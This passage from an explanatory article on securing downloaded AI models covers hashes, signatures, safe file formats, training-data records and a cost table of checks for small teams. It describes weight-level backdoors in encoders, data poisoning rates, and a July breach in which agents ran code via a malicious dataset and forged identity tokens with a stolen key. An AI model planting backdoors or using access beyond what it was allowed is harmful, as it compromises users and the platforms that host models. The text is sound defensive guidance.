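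A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because people often convert models to another file format or round the weights to save memory, and both change the hash. A user who has the original can check for tampering by comparing the weights directly, since a faithful conversion should leave only rounding differences. For an encoder from an unknown laboratory, there may be no original to compare with.

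### Signatures and stolen keys

A publisher can also digitally sign a model's hash. An intruder who replaces both the model and its hash can't produce a valid signature without the publisher's secret key.

The user verifies the signature with the publisher's public key, so they have to know which key that is. Someone impersonating OpenAI can sign a file with their own key, and the signature will be valid for that key. If the user has the right key, a valid signature shows who signed the model, but it doesn't show that the signer is honest or that their training data was clean.

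The publisher must also keep the key secret. In the July breach, according to noze, the agents found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which give programs access to internal systems. They could then make valid tokens themselves. That key wasn't used to sign model files, but someone who stole a publisher's model-signing key could sign backdoored weights in the same way.

### Safe file formats

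Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs as the file loads. Tech Jack Solutions reports two incidents on Hugging Face within ten days that exploited this weakness. It warns that PickleScan, a tool that checks these files for dangerous code, wasn't sufficient on its own, and recommends inspecting any compressed files that come with the model.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. A repository may also contain ordinary Python code, but according to Hive Security, the widely used Transformers library doesn't run it unless the user explicitly allows it. These precautions matter most for AI agents that download models while they work, because malicious code could use all of the agent's permissions.

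A safe file format such as safetensors does not protect against BadEncoder or TransTroj, because these attacks change only the weights, and the format stores altered weights as accurately as clean ones. The format can help against backdoors in a model's executable structure, but only if the user loads the weights into a trusted copy of that structure. A website that labels a file "safe" because it passed a malware scan could therefore lead users to believe that the model has no backdoor.

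Datasets can carry malicious code too. The July breach started when a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' code. A user who downloads pictures for fine-tuning should therefore apply the same precautions to the software that loads them.

### What training-data records can show

A model's hash and signature don't help when an honest publisher has trained it on poisoned data. A record of the training data might help if it lists each source and includes a hash for each item. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so the picture at an address can change after the dataset's creator has looked at it. A hash of each picture would reveal the change.

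A record doesn't show that the items were harmless, and checking them by hand takes a lot of work. The earlier calculation for triggers in a test set also gives the number of items that an inspector must choose at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned item:

- For the attacks on unlabelled pictures, which poisoned 0.5% of the collection, it is about 600.
- For Carlini and Terzis's 0.01%, it is about 30,000.
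- For the largest models in Souly and colleagues' study, it is about 1.9 million documents, if the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

The inspector would also have to recognise the poisoned item. Gibberish and captions that don't match their pictures are easy to notice, but web data has plenty of both without any attack. A faint trigger would be much harder to see.

Records of training data become more useful after someone discovers an attack. If researchers find poisoned images on a website, users can look up which encoders were trained on data from that site and stop using them or test them more thoroughly. Without a record, users would have to rely on what the publisher tells them.

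In principle, a user could also retrain the model from the recorded data to check that the publisher hadn't altered the weights afterwards. For the larger version of CLIP mentioned at the beginning, this would take about 10,700 processor-days. The new weights would probably differ from the published ones even if the publisher hadn't altered them, because training involves random choices and small numerical differences. If the data was poisoned, retraining would probably plant the backdoor again.

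The European Union's AI Act may lead more companies to keep such records. Tech Jack Solutions describes supply-chain integrity as a documented requirement for high-risk systems under the Act. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, but it doesn't prescribe a particular check. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

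### Choosing checks for a small team

A small team can do the easiest checks for every model it downloads. It should follow a link from the publisher's own website, choose a safetensors file, leave repository code disabled, and save the file's hash and exact version. The team can use the saved hash to detect any later replacement of the file, though not to establish that the first download was clean. If someone later reports a file as malicious, the team can also quickly check whether it has used that file.

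If the publisher is unknown or the training data came from the open web, the team also needs to test the model's behaviour, for example by scanning the encoder and comparing it with trusted models. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a team of a few people with one or two downloaded encoders.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Cost to a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link from the publisher's own website | Most lookalike accounts | A breach of the website or account, a dishonest publisher, poisoned data | Minutes |
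| Matching the hash to one from a separate source | Any change to the file since someone calculated that hash | A backdoor already in the original file | Minutes |
| Verifying the publisher's signature | Changes by anyone without the secret key | A stolen key, a dishonest publisher, poisoned data | An hour or two to set up, if the publisher signs its models |
| Using a weights-only format with repository code disabled | Malicious code that runs when pickle files load or from the repository's own scripts | Any backdoor in the weights, flaws in the loading software | Minutes, or a few hours if the model needs converting |
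| Scanning files for malware | Code that the scanner recognises | New or well-hidden code, any backdoor in the weights | Minutes |
| Reading the training-data record | Use of sources already known to be poisoned, if the record is accurate and complete | Poisoning that nobody has discovered, changes to the weights after training | Hours |
| Inspecting a random sample of the data | Widespread, visible poisoning, with high probability | Rare or hard-to-see poisoning | Hours for 600 pictures, weeks for 30,000 |
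| Retraining from the recorded data | Weights altered by the publisher, if the team uses its own retrained model | Poisoned data | Out of reach for a model the size of CLIP |
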